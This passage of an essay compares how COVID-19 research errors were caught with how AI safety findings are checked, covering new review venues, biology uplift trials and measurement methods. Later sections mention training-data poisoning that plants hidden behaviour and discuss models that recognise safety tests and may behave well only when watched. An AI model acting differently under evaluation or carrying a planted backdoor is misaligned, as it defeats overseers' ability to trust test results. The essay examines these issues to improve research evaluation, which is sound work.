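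For some errors, d is probably low. Once a trial reaches a journal, nobody can go back and conceal the assignment of patients or measure an outcome that the investigators did not record. Reviewers can ask for a clearer report or a more modest conclusion, but they do not reliably get either. Davidson and colleagues cite a study of 78 trials in which the preprints and journal articles were about equally complete, and both were often poor. Among about 250 trial reports in the same project, only 14% adequately described harms. In 104 trials, about half of those checked, the main outcomes in the report did not match those in the registry, and only 16 of these reports disclosed the change.

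The comparisons also leave out every preprint that never reached a journal, and these may include the worst papers. Davidson and colleagues found that the unpublished trials resembled the published ones in size, funding and other basic characteristics, but they could not tell whether journals had rejected any for unsupported conclusions. The Egyptian ivermectin preprint had no journal version, so this kind of comparison could not count it. Peer review also let some unreliable papers through, including Surgisphere's two papers in leading journals.

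Some authors post a preprint only after a journal has reviewed it. In a survey that Brierley and colleagues cite, 86% of bioRxiv authors said they had posted before receiving reviews from their first-choice journal. Some of the others had already revised their papers in response to reviewers, so comparing their preprints with the final articles would miss those corrections.

### Retractions and withdrawals

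Lippi and Mattiuzzi (2024), in *Articles’ retraction during the pandemic*, searched the Scopus database for papers from January 2020 to July 2024. They counted 0.13% of those on COVID-19 as retracted, half the rate that Whitaker and colleagues cite. The rates for sepsis (0.32%) and cancer (0.57%) were higher. The method is crude because it relied on the keywords "retraction" and "retracted", which an article about retractions could also have.

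Preprint withdrawals are rare too. *Comparative analysis of retracted pre-print and peer-reviewed articles on COVID-19* (Sra, Arora and colleagues, 2022) found 40 withdrawn preprints and 143 retracted journal articles up to March 2022. The withdrawn preprints amount to about 0.06% of the 68,150 COVID-19 preprints that Whitaker and colleagues counted, although their count runs to the end of 2022. The median time to withdrawal was 29 days for preprints and 139 days for articles. Sra and colleagues conclude that posting preprints helps scientists find errors sooner.

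That may be true, but the rules for withdrawing preprints could produce the same result. bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) allows authors to withdraw a paper, and allows the server to do so if an author's institution reports fraud or unethical behaviour. Readers with concerns have to approach the institution, because bioRxiv lacks the resources to investigate. Authors who accept a criticism can withdraw within days, as the Delhi team did with its HIV preprint. If the authors refuse and their institution does nothing, the preprint stays up without a label and isn't counted in the statistics.

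Papers are often retracted for reasons other than a wrong finding. *Retractions of COVID-19-Related Research Publications During and After the Pandemic* (Mattoon, Casadevall and Fang, 2025) examined 244 retractions. Error accounted for 20.9% and manipulated peer review for 18.4%. More than half involved problems that journals could have found before publication, including plagiarism, missing ethics approval and the journals' own mistakes. A paper with a faked peer review can still have correct results. Journals also don't normally retract a paper because its sample was too small, although Wynants and colleagues rated 90% of the prediction models in the final version of their review at high risk of bias.

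### The cases side by side

None of the projects reported its full cost, so the table describes the labour instead.

| Mechanism | Coverage | Delay | Errors it could reveal | Raw data | Labour | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-NMA and PAHO living reviews | Hundreds of drug trials (924 for PAHO) | Updates every one to four weeks | Outdated summaries, flawed design, missing outcomes | No, summary figures | Review teams for over three years | Guideline developers, health officials |
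| Cochrane's living reviews | About half of 241 eligible trials | Median of 152 days from search to publication | The same, until updates stopped | No, summary figures | Authors with other jobs, plus editors | Not measured |
| REACT steroid analysis | Seven trials | 58 days after last follow-up | Flawed design, selective reporting | No, totals from trial teams | Weekly calls among trial leaders | WHO guideline panel |
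| Critics of ivermectin trials | A handful of trials | Eight months for the main preprint | Fabricated data, impossible statistics | Yes, for the main trial | A student and a few scientists | Research Square, authors of a meta-analysis |
| Prediction-model review | 606 models and tests of models | Two weeks at first, 18 months at the end | Flawed design, wrong analysis | No | Two reviewers per entry | Researchers choosing models to test |
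| *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19* | About 1% of preprints on the two main servers | Ten days for the Yan preprint, otherwise unknown | Flawed design, overstated conclusions | Only if public | Mostly volunteers, with a grant | Journalists |
| Organised volunteers | 527 papers for the Johns Hopkins group, fewer for others | Median of 30 days for Johns Hopkins | Flawed design, overstated conclusions | Only if public | Academics, students and trainees | Few journal editors |
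| Readers of the HIV preprint | One preprint | Hours | Wrong analysis, overstated conclusion | Yes, public databases | Minutes per check | The preprint's authors |
| Critics of Surgisphere | Two papers | Six days for the *Lancet* paper | Data that nobody could verify | No, the company refused | An open letter with over 100 signatures | Co-authors, journals |

None of these projects measured its detection rate, the share of existing errors that it found, and the comparisons of preprints with journal articles did not measure one for journals. The table lists errors that each mechanism could reveal. It leans towards famous cases because it cannot include errors that everyone missed.

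Coverage limits how many errors a mechanism can catch. If *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19* had picked its preprints at random, even perfect reviewers would have caught only about 1% of the errors on the two servers. The editors looked for important papers, so they may have done better, especially if errors are weighted by how many people read them. The limit for reader comments is about 16%, because 84% of the COVID-19 preprints in Fraser and colleagues' sample had no comments. Living reviews tried to include every eligible trial, so their limit was much higher, but their standard methods did not look for fabricated data.

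To measure the share of errors a mechanism catches, researchers would need a sample of preprints whose errors they knew from an independent source. They could audit preprints by obtaining the data and rerunning the analysis. Suppose 5% of preprints have a serious error and an audit takes a day, which is Wilkinson's minimum for investigating a trial. Finding 100 preprints with serious errors would take about 2,000 audits, or roughly nine years of work for one person. If a mechanism caught 50 of those 100, the 95% interval for its detection rate would run from about 40% to 60%.

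Every mechanism would have to review the same papers. Otherwise, a journal that covers 1% of preprints would probably review only one of the 100 flawed ones. The researchers would also need to count false alarms among the sound papers, since a reviewer who flagged every paper would have a perfect detection rate.

Other methods take less work. Researchers could plant errors in sound manuscripts, though planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. They could also look for contradictions in the reported statistics, as *Comparing the prevalence of statistical reporting inconsistencies in COVID-19 preprints* did for COVID-19 preprints and matched preprints on other subjects. This check does not need a journal version, but it covers only one kind of mistake.

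### Did access to the data matter most?

The pattern in the table may reflect access to data more than the format of the review. Critics of the HIV preprint succeeded within hours because anyone could search the protein databases. Lawrence found the copied patients in the Egyptian ivermectin trial only by looking at the raw file. The *Lancet* paper's co-authors retracted it when Surgisphere would not give their auditors the full dataset. De Jong's team needed individual patient records to show how poorly even the best prediction models were calibrated. The journal reviewers who missed Surgisphere's problems and the two teams of meta-analysts who missed those in the ivermectin trial had not examined the raw data.

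Only 19% of the 556 studies that Oikonomidi and colleagues identified had a public dataset, and another 33% promised data on request. Brierley and colleagues found that data availability was limited for 38% of their sample and that some links to supporting files did not work.

However, several mechanisms did well without raw data. REACT got a reliable answer from totals. Wynants and colleagues found small samples and badly chosen controls by reading the papers, and four reviewers rejected Yan's preprint based on its own data and methods. Even where the data were false or suspect, readers could see early warning signs in the papers themselves. The Egyptian preprint's tables contained impossible standard deviations, and Watson's letter about Surgisphere relied largely on what the *Lancet* paper reported.

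Access is also useless until somebody has a reason to look. Lawrence examined the Egyptian data only after he had noticed copied text.

Raw data therefore seem to have mattered most for proving fabrication. Finding a flawed design or an overstated conclusion depended on a specialist's time, which was scarce. The format mattered less than either, since critics could make the same point in a letter, a comment thread or a formal review. A better test would compare how often readers found serious errors in preprints with public data and in similar preprints without it. None of the studies above did this.

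### Was somebody waiting for the answer?

Another possible explanation is that mechanisms worked when a particular user needed the result. REACT supplied results to a WHO panel that was already meeting, and the *BMJ* reviewers collected the outcomes the panel had asked for. PAHO served health ministries and kept updating for three and a half years. Mechanisms achieved less when no user was waiting for the result. Editors invited few of the 2,000 volunteer reviewers, and 13 of Cochrane's 25 living reviews never had an update.

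But demand alone was not enough, since Outbreak Science Rapid PREreview received far more requests than reviews. Demand was not always necessary either. No official commissioned the criticism of the HIV preprint, and Lawrence came across the ivermectin trial through his coursework. WHO's involvement may also get too much credit for the steroid analysis. Panels tend to wait for answers to important questions, and those questions also attract large, well-run trials. RECOVERY's results were fairly clear before REACT pooled any data.

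Having a user waiting for its results seems to better explain whether a team kept working and whether anyone used those results than whether the team found errors. Ivermectin is the clearest example of errors getting through despite strong demand for a meta-analysis. Governments were already distributing the drug and doctors wanted a cheap treatment, but the first meta-analyses included false data.

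What users stood to lose may have mattered more than how urgently they wanted an answer. Investigators whose hydroxychloroquine trials had stopped had good reason to look for faults in the *Lancet* paper. Doctors hoping for a cheap treatment had less reason to doubt that ivermectin cut deaths by 90%. The US National Institutes of Health and WHO would have had to defend a mistaken recommendation, and neither endorsed routine use of the drug on the strength of the early trials.

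## What AI safety research has now

AI safety researchers, like COVID-19 researchers in 2020, often release findings before anyone outside the team has checked them. Later checks depend largely on who takes an interest. Four projects try to improve on this: a journal that pays its reviewers, a report written for governments, a database of risks, and an organisation that pays experts to evaluate papers in public.

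### Where the findings appear

Many AI safety papers first appear on arXiv, a preprint server whose moderators screen submissions but don't peer-review them. AI companies also publish research on their own websites, and when they release a major new model they usually publish a system card, which describes tests of the model, for example to see whether it would help someone make a weapon or try to deceive its users. Outside evaluators sometimes run some of the tests, but the company largely decides what the card covers. Readers can look for oddities in the published figures, as Surgisphere's critics did, but they usually can't inspect the underlying records.

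Researchers also publish a great deal on forums, mainly LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where posts appear immediately and readers comment and vote on them. The Alignment Forum is for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A collection of alignment research compiled in 2022 contained 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal websites, but only 1,079 full-length papers. These proportions depend partly on where the compilers looked and may have changed since.

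Machine-learning researchers publish mostly through conferences, which review all their submissions at once. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of a yearly conference, described the drawbacks when it dropped its single deadline in October 2026. The organisers had to assign every reviewer at the same time, so they often chose people who were available instead of people who knew the subject. They also had little time to replace a reviewer who failed to deliver. The journal now takes submissions all year and expects editors to choose reviewers who know the topic.

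### The Alignment Journal

*The Alignment Journal*, a new journal for alignment research, opened for submissions on 22 October 2026. In the launch post, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) name its three main innovations: paid and attributed review, published review summaries, and the use of language models in editorial work.

The founders of the Alignment Journal see peer review as a public good in short supply, because a careful review helps everyone who might read the paper but brings the reviewer little benefit. In the journal's first announcement, they describe reviewers' attention as the scarce resource, which was also the main constraint on *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19*. They think existing venues serve theoretical work particularly badly. Conferences favour papers that improve a score on a standard test, and often lack suitable reviewers for other kinds of work. Forums are quick,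 but their readers follow trends and hype, and a well-received post carries little weight with universities.

They chose a journal over a conference because they wanted to publish all year and recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields, whereas conferences draw many of their reviewers from the people submitting papers. They also wanted to avoid organising an event.

Some researchers doubt that peer review is worth reproducing. A commenter on *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, an older forum post, said that after several published physics papers, reviewers' only useful feedback had been to correct a typo in an equation. The founders are betting that reviewers will do better if they are paid and publicly credited.

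### How the journal pays reviewers

In April 2026 the founders expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for each review, and offered this schedule as a starting point:

pay = q × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 if the reviewer writes the summary

Here q is 1 for a standard review and 2 for an excellent one. The page count excludes appendices, and "weeks early" is counted from a four-week deadline. A 20-page paper has a base rate of $500. A standard review within three weeks is one week early, so it earns $500 + $100 = $600. If the reviewer also writes the summary, an excellent review within two weeks earns 2 × $500 + $200 + $300 = $1,500.

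The schedule pays more for quality than for speed on long papers. An excellent review of the 20-page paper delivered on the deadline earns $1,000, while a standard one delivered three weeks early earns $800. For papers under ten pages, speed earns more. A five-page paper has a base rate of $200, so an excellent review on the deadline earns $400 and a standard one three weeks early earns $500. Reviewers also know when they will finish, but they can't be sure the editor will rate their work excellent.

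The founders thought spending an average of about $3,000 a paper would be reasonable, since a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000. Under the draft schedule, two excellent reviews of a 20-page paper, delivered within two weeks, plus one summary would cost $2,700.

They had already tried a cheaper version for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, another $200 if it was excellent, and $100 for writing the summary. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so reviewing a paper cost about $850, including the summary.

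The pilot is weak evidence that payment works. When the founders described it in April, they had not yet paid or surveyed the reviewers. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies. The pilot had no speed bonus and no unpaid comparison group, and the conference's own deadlines may have explained the promptness.

Paying reviewers also creates problems. Editors decide which reviews are excellent, so they could favour friends. Some foreign students and government researchers may not be allowed to accept the money, and these may include people at government AI institutes, whose expertise the journal would particularly want. The founders planned to let reviewers who can't accept the money direct it to a charity instead.

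### What a review summary adds

Each published paper comes with the authors' abstract and a summary by one of its reviewers. The summary explains the paper's contents, strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and who would benefit from reading it. The founders first called it a "reviewer abstract". They argued that journals waste most of a reviewer's work by reducing it to a decision to accept or reject, while a full transcript of the discussion is hard for outsiders to follow.

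The pilot shows how a reviewer's summary can give readers information they need to decide whether to rely on a finding. Aryeh Brill submitted a mathematical model in which general abilities appear abruptly once an AI model passes a certain size. His abstract presents this as a result. In the summary, the reviewer Rif A. Saurous agrees that it is the most important finding, but points out that the paper does not explain why the jump occurs. Saurous also warns that nothing in the mathematical model actually learns, and that it is unclear which values of its parameters are realistic.

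Reviewers in the pilot were instructed to describe a paper's faults and not give it an overall rating. This seems sensible because reviewers for *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19* often agreed about a paper's faults but gave it different ratings. Without a rating, though, a busy reader has to read several paragraphs.

### Where language models come in

The founders did not plan to ban language models, which reviewers could easily use in secret. Authors and reviewers would remain responsible for whatever they submitted. The journal's own plans covered three tasks:

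- Before review, software would look for mistakes that an editor could quickly confirm. If it proved accurate, the journal might later return flagged papers to their authors automatically, with an explanation and an invitation to resubmit.
- A model would suggest reviewers, including people in other fields whom the editors did not know. A bad suggestion costs little, because the editor can ignore it.
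- A specialised service would write an extra report on the paper, for about $30 to $50. Human reviewers would see it only after submitting their own reports, so that it did not steer their first judgement.

The third task would add less than 2% to a $3,000 review budget. The first could save reviewers more time, but false alarms would give authors extra work before any person had looked at the paper.

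### Which terms survived to launch

The founders called their April terms tentative. The journal opened with most of the features they had emphasised, and one recommendation had become a requirement.

| Term | April 2026 proposal | At launch or shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Roughly $500 to $2,000 a review | Reviewers are paid; the home page lists no amounts |
| Speed bonus | $100 for each week early | A bonus for being early; no amount listed |
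| Summary | One for every accepted paper | Kept, now called a "review summary" |
| Choosing reviewers | Public list of papers, with self-nomination | In use |
| Preprints | Strongly encouraged | Required, with a few exceptions |
| Publication elsewhere | Probably not allowed | Not allowed, apart from preprints and substantially expanded conference or workshop papers |
| Confidential review and withdrawal | Planned | Not mentioned on the home page |

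After the Alignment Journal launched, its home page listed four papers under review. They needed nine reviewers in total but had three, and two of the papers had none. Editors may still have been inviting people, so these numbers are weak evidence of how long reviews will take. But even a journal that pays reviewers has to find people with the right expertise and enough time. The founders have promised to publish figures on turnaround, reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction, which few of the COVID-19 projects published.

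### Why a failed paper gets no verdict

Under the April design, reviewers and authors would discuss a paper in private. If the editors accepted it, the journal would publish the summary and, by default, the reviewers' names. If they rejected it, the journal would publish nothing about its faults.

Authors did not have to endorse the summary, and they could also withdraw the paper after acceptance if they disliked the summary's wording and could not get the reviewers or editors to change it. The journal would then publish neither the paper nor the summary. The founders expected this to be rare, and saw very little conflict over summaries in the pilot. Still, reviewers have some reason to soften blunt criticism, because a withdrawal could undo months of work.

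The journal publishes no assessment of the papers it rejects. If it sends 50 papers to two reviewers each and publishes 20, 60 of the 100 reviews lead to no public assessment, including most of those that found serious errors. The rejected papers stay online as preprints, because authors must post one before submitting, and the next reader has to find the same errors. *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19* published its unfavourable reviews too.

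The April plan had two partial remedies. The journal lists papers under review, so an attentive reader could notice that a paper had disappeared, but could not tell whether its authors withdrew it or the editors rejected it. Reviewers could also adapt their comments and post them elsewhere, though that would be extra work, and a junior researcher might not want to criticise a senior one in public.

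The founders had good reasons for confidentiality. They expected private discussion to be more honest and less combative, and wanted to protect reviewers from retaliation. Authors might also refuse to submit to a new journal if a rejection came with a public list of faults. The design suits a journal meant to identify good papers, but it is much less useful for warning people about bad ones, whose authors may never submit them.

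### What the journal leaves out

The journal's scope is narrower than its name suggests. *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel, and Scope*, a notice from shortly before the launch, asks for claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. A theorem qualifies, as does a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems are also welcome. But editors will reject without review:

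- tests of what a model can do or tends to do, unless they come with a theoretical or conceptual advance
- papers that introduce benchmarks or datasets
- attacks and defences that do not engage with theory
- reports of what researchers found inside a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish

These exclusions make sense for a small journal, because conferences already publish much of this work. They also rule out system cards and mean that the journal will rarely check findings a government or company might act on quickly, such as a claim that a new safeguard stops 95% of attacks.

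The journal is seeking more negative results, including refutations of published papers and counterexamples to claimed guarantees. A critic could therefore respond publicly to a flawed paper by writing a new paper that refutes it. This would take longer than publishing an existing review, but the refutation would itself go through peer review.

Independence from AI companies is another concern. The journal's first-year funding came mainly from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, with additional support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In the comments on *An Alignment Journal*, the forum version of the first announcement, an organiser said that the journal would consider personal donations from current or former employees of leading AI companies. The journal's two boards include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Excluding staff from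 those companies would deprive the journal of much of the field's expertise. The journal has created an ombudsman role for complaints about editors, but in April it had not yet decided on a conflict-of-interest policy.

### The International AI Safety Report

A government official who wants to know what AI safety research has found needs a synthesis more than a review of any single paper. The *International AI Safety Report* is the best-known attempt at such a synthesis. Governments commissioned it after an AI summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and the first full edition came out in January 2025.

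The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and about 100 experts contribute to it. A panel nominated by some 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations comments on drafts, but the independent researchers who write the report decide its content. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

The writers cite preprints and company reports as well as peer-reviewed papers, because waiting for journals would exclude much of the evidence. The first edition lists signs of a good source, including an original contribution, a fair account of earlier work and possible objections, clear methods, openness about limitations, and influence among scientists. Judging sources by influence favours work that is already well known, which is a risk in a field where attention is uneven. The reference list marks sources from AI companies with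 an asterisk, so readers can see where a claim depends on a developer's account of its own product.

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report was out of date before it was published. The writers finished in early December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced o3, a model that did much better on several hard tests of reasoning and programming. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, added a note about o3 at the front.

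The team judged that the field was moving too quickly for one publication a year, so it added Key Updates, short reports between the yearly editions. The October 2025 update, on capabilities, reported that much of the recent progress had come from training models to reason step by step and giving them more computing power while they worked on an answer, and less from building larger models. It also reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

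The November update covered safeguards and risk management. It described research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data planted a hidden behaviour in a model. It also reported that the number of companies with published frameworks for managing serious risks had more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12.

The updates added to the January text without replacing it. An official reading the full report in December 2025 would have needed the two shorter documents to correct its old account of capabilities. The second full edition, published in February 2026, combined the material and focused on emerging risks from the most capable systems. By December 2026 that edition was ten months old, so it could not cover any model released since the winter.

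The report summarises research but is not a systematic review. Its writers cover dozens of questions and choose sources by expert judgement, without rating each study's risk of bias or pooling the results. Readers can check the cited studies, but they have no list of the studies the writers considered and left out.

That choice has advantages. Much AI safety research consists of single experiments on different models, and averaging them would often make no more sense than averaging the COVID-19 prediction models. Experts can also explain how a finding about an older model might apply to a newer one, which a formula would not do. But if the writers all overlook something, there is no fixed search to reveal it. The country panel gives some protection because its members come from governments with different interests.

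### A database of risks

The AI Risk Repository, which researchers at MIT launched in August 2024, uses methods closer to those of a systematic review. The team searched the literature for documents that classify AI risks, extracted each risk, and sorted it by cause and by subject. The cause covers whether a person or an AI system is responsible, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after release. The subject is one of seven areas, such as misinformation or privacy and security.

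The first version of the repository contained 777 risks from 43 documents. By the end of 2025, after several updates, it contained more than 1,700 from 74 documents. It is therefore a living resource, unlike many of the COVID-19 reviews. But it records only which risks people have described, not how likely they are or how well a safeguard works. Many entries overlap, so a longer list does not mean that AI has become more dangerous. The repository is most useful for checking whether a safety plan omits a category of harm.

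### The Unjournal

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate papers already posted elsewhere. It publishes the evaluations with ratings, a manager's summary and any response from the authors. Since it is not a journal, it does not accept or reject papers, and it publishes unfavorable evaluations as well as favorable ones. *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19* did not regularly publish authors' replies.

The Unjournal's *For prospective evaluators* offers $100 to $300 per evaluation, plus $100 for promptness, although the terms were changing according to a note from August 2024. At those rates, two evaluations would cost $200 to $800, no more than the Alignment Journal's pilot. Evaluators can sign their work or stay anonymous, and each evaluation gets a permanent identifier, so other researchers can cite it.

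The Unjournal concentrates on economics and other quantitative social science, but its *Research candidates for evaluation* page also lists AI governance and catastrophic risks within its scope. The page scores each candidate paper from 0 to 100 on how much an evaluation would help, rather than on the paper's quality. Some scores come from AI alone and others include human ratings. A preliminary test of the scores' stability used 192 ratings of 24 papers, eight per paper. Such scores could direct reviewers to papers that matter to a decision but have attracted little attention.

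In April 2026, The Unjournal's team was still deciding how far to go into AI safety (*Team Discussion*, 2026). It was considering whether to cover more technical work without duplicating the Alignment Journal, and whether a faster, lighter process would suit AI governance. It was also discussing whether it should still evaluate *How Well Does RL Scale?*, a post that the philosopher Toby Ord had published six months earlier, in October 2025. Ord had used a chain of calculations, partly based on charts with some of the numbers removed, to argue that one important way of training AI models was close to its effective limit. A paid expert could usefully check this claim, since it was prominent, quantitative and relevant to forecasts.

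## Which of these mechanisms would work for AI safety findings

None of the four AI safety projects pools experiments into a single estimate or gives its reviewers access to an AI company's records. COVID-19 researchers pooled trials and, in a few cases, obtained the raw data. But they had the advantage that a drug like dexamethasone did not change between March and September 2020, whereas AI companies may replace a model before anyone has finished studying it.

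### A living meta-analysis of novice trials

Uplift trials, which measure how much an AI model improves people's performance, are the AI safety experiments most like drug trials. Researchers randomly assign some people to use AI and others to use only the internet, then compare their results on the same task. Biology gets the most attention, because a model that let untrained people do advanced laboratory work might help someone make a weapon.

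*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

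Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62), where a ratio above 1 would mean AI helped. The interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Partial progress was more informative, since the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

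A living review of such trials could have this protocol:

- Question: how much does access to current AI models, on top of the internet, change the share of novices who complete practical laboratory work?
- Eligible studies: trials that randomly assign novices to AI or to the internet alone, whether or not a journal has published them.
- Common outcome: the share of people who complete the task, with the furthest step each person reached as a second outcome.
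- Update trigger: a new trial, or the release of a model clearly stronger than those in the existing trials. A new model would not change the estimate, but the reviewers would mark the estimate as out of date.

Finding the trials would take little work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, lists ten earlier trials, including ones by RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic, and Romero-Severson and colleagues. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices problems to solve at a computer. The AI company Reflection describes a small trial it ran on its own model in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The table applies the protocol to the main candidates.

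| Trial | People | Task | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Written plan | No, not laboratory work |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written answers | No, not laboratory work |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Written plan | No, not laboratory work |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory work | Only if assignment was random |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory work | Yes |
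| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 | Computer-based problems | No, not laboratory work |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | Laboratory work | Yes |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 139 in the biology part | Written plan | No, not laboratory work |
| Reflection, 2026 | A small group | Written plan | No, compared two AI models |

At most three trials qualify, and one of them had 153 of the 171 participants. The pooled estimate would mostly reflect that trial's result.

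Relaxing the rules to add the computer-based study would make the pooled result misleading. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (2.63 to 6.87). Under the inverse-variance method, their study would get 86% of the weight, and the pooled ratio would be 3.3 (2.1 to 5.2), with an I² of 84%. This would look like strong evidence that AI more than triples novices' success, but most of it would come from people answering questions at a desk. The less relevant result would outweigh the more relevant one because test scores are easy to measure precisely and completed laboratory work is rare.

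*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point more generally, warning that policymakers can't combine studies with different definitions and outcomes. Even "uplift" has no settled meaning. RAND has used it for any improvement in human performance from AI, and OpenAI for changes in performance between versions of a model. Gupta and colleagues count an improvement as uplift only if it is statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale.

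### Models that go out of date before the results are pooled

Two new models came out during the laboratory trial, one of them in its last week, and Hong and colleagues let the AI group use both. Guidelines for these trials recommend fixed versions. Allowing the new models made the result less clear, because it covers a mixture of older and newer ones, but a trial with fixed versions would have tested only models that people would soon stop using. The preprint appeared 180 days after the last session. By November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, could report that newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants. The trial is still evidence about mid-2025 models, but it is weak evidence of how much current models would help.

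Simply pooling more trials would not solve this. If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is more than four trials of 153 people. A researcher who helped run the laboratory trial proposes holding one every six months, in a personal post on the website of the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026). At that rate, the fifth trial would start two years after the first.

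The pooled estimate would also be wrong. Suppose four equally precise trials test four successive generations of models, and the true ratios are 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0. Their average on the log scale is about 1.7, far below the 3.0 for the models people are using. Adding participants would narrow the interval around 1.7 but would not move the estimate closer to 3.0.

Reviewers could instead link the generations through shared comparisons, as in a network meta-analysis:

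log(new model ÷ internet) = log(new model ÷ old model) + log(old model ÷ internet)

Here each ratio compares two success rates. Uncertainty accumulates along a chain of comparisons because the squared standard errors also add up. If every comparison has a standard error of 0.3, a chain of two has a standard error of √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, and a chain of four has one of 0.6. With a standard error of 0.6, an estimated doubling would have an interval from about 0.6 to 6.5.

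METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind of comparison for programming. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, each using one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

Trials that compare people working with and without AI may become impractical, leaving only comparisons between models. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) found in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a growing number of software developers refused to join a trial in which they might have to work without AI. This probably made AI look less useful than it was, because the developers who benefited most stayed away. Biology novices depend less on AI for their work, but in a few years they may also refuse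 to join such trials.

The best design may be a single trial that never closes and adds new participants as companies release new models. The researcher who proposed six-monthly trials on METR's website also suggests this design for periods when policymakers need constant evidence. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. The results would go into a public table by model and date, and reviewers would pool only results for similar models. The trial teams should also agree beforehand on which outcomes to measure, as the steroid trial teams did.

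Public registration of trials would be even more important in AI safety than in medicine. An advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts considered the risks before authorising publication of the laboratory trial. Such a board might reasonably hold back a trial that found a large effect. The published evidence would then be too reassuring, but a registry would at least show that a trial was missing.

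People who assess biological risk would probably use the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of this risk converged after the forecasters saw the trial's results. But the forecasters had also seen each other's forecasts, which alone might have caused the convergence.

### How often models suspect a test

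If a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, a good safety test result is little evidence of how it behaves otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Other teams measure this tendency differently, so averaging their figures would be a mistake.

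One problem is deciding what counts as a model suspecting that it is being tested. In 100 test conversations, a model might mention the possibility of a test in 96, conclude that it is being tested in 40, and change its behaviour in 10. Researchers could truthfully report any of these figures as the rate of suspicion. The rate of changed behaviour would matter most for safety and is the hardest to measure.

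The unit matters as well. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of mentioning a possible test at each step of a task, independently of the other steps. Over 20 steps, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 96%

Two teams could report 15% and 96% for the same behaviour. A longer task would raise the second figure even if the model had not become more suspicious.

How often a model suspects a test also depends on the setting. A contrived story about a company with a terrible secret is more likely to make it suspicious than a request to fix a spreadsheet is. Researchers also need to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it does so in 96% of tests, it can tell tests from real use well if the rate in real conversations is 2%, but hardly at all if that rate is 95%. A falling rate could mean that the model has stopped writing its suspicions down.

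A living appraisal of the methods would still help. The team that reviewed COVID-19 prediction models did something similar, rating studies with PROBAST instead of pooling them. For each published measurement, two reviewers could record:

- what a model had to write or do to count as suspicious
- whether the rate was per step, per conversation or per scenario
- who or what judged the transcripts, and how often two judges agreed
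- how often the model suspected a test in ordinary use
- whether suspicion changed the model's behaviour

Readers could then compare two models when the methods matched, and researchers could see which measurements nobody had tried. A small team could probably keep up with the suspicion tests, since it would have far fewer papers and system cards to review than the prediction-model team did. Its main difficulty would be that companies leave out some of the answers.

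### Reviewing preprints and system cards unasked

System cards are good candidates for unrequested review because companies and governments rely on them and the Alignment Journal does not accept them. AI safety has fewer important documents than COVID-19 research did, so a programme like *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19* could cover a useful share of them. If 100 experts each wrote two reviews a year, about eight documents a month could receive two reviews each. That might cover the major system cards and a few of the most widely read preprints, but most other work would go unreviewed.

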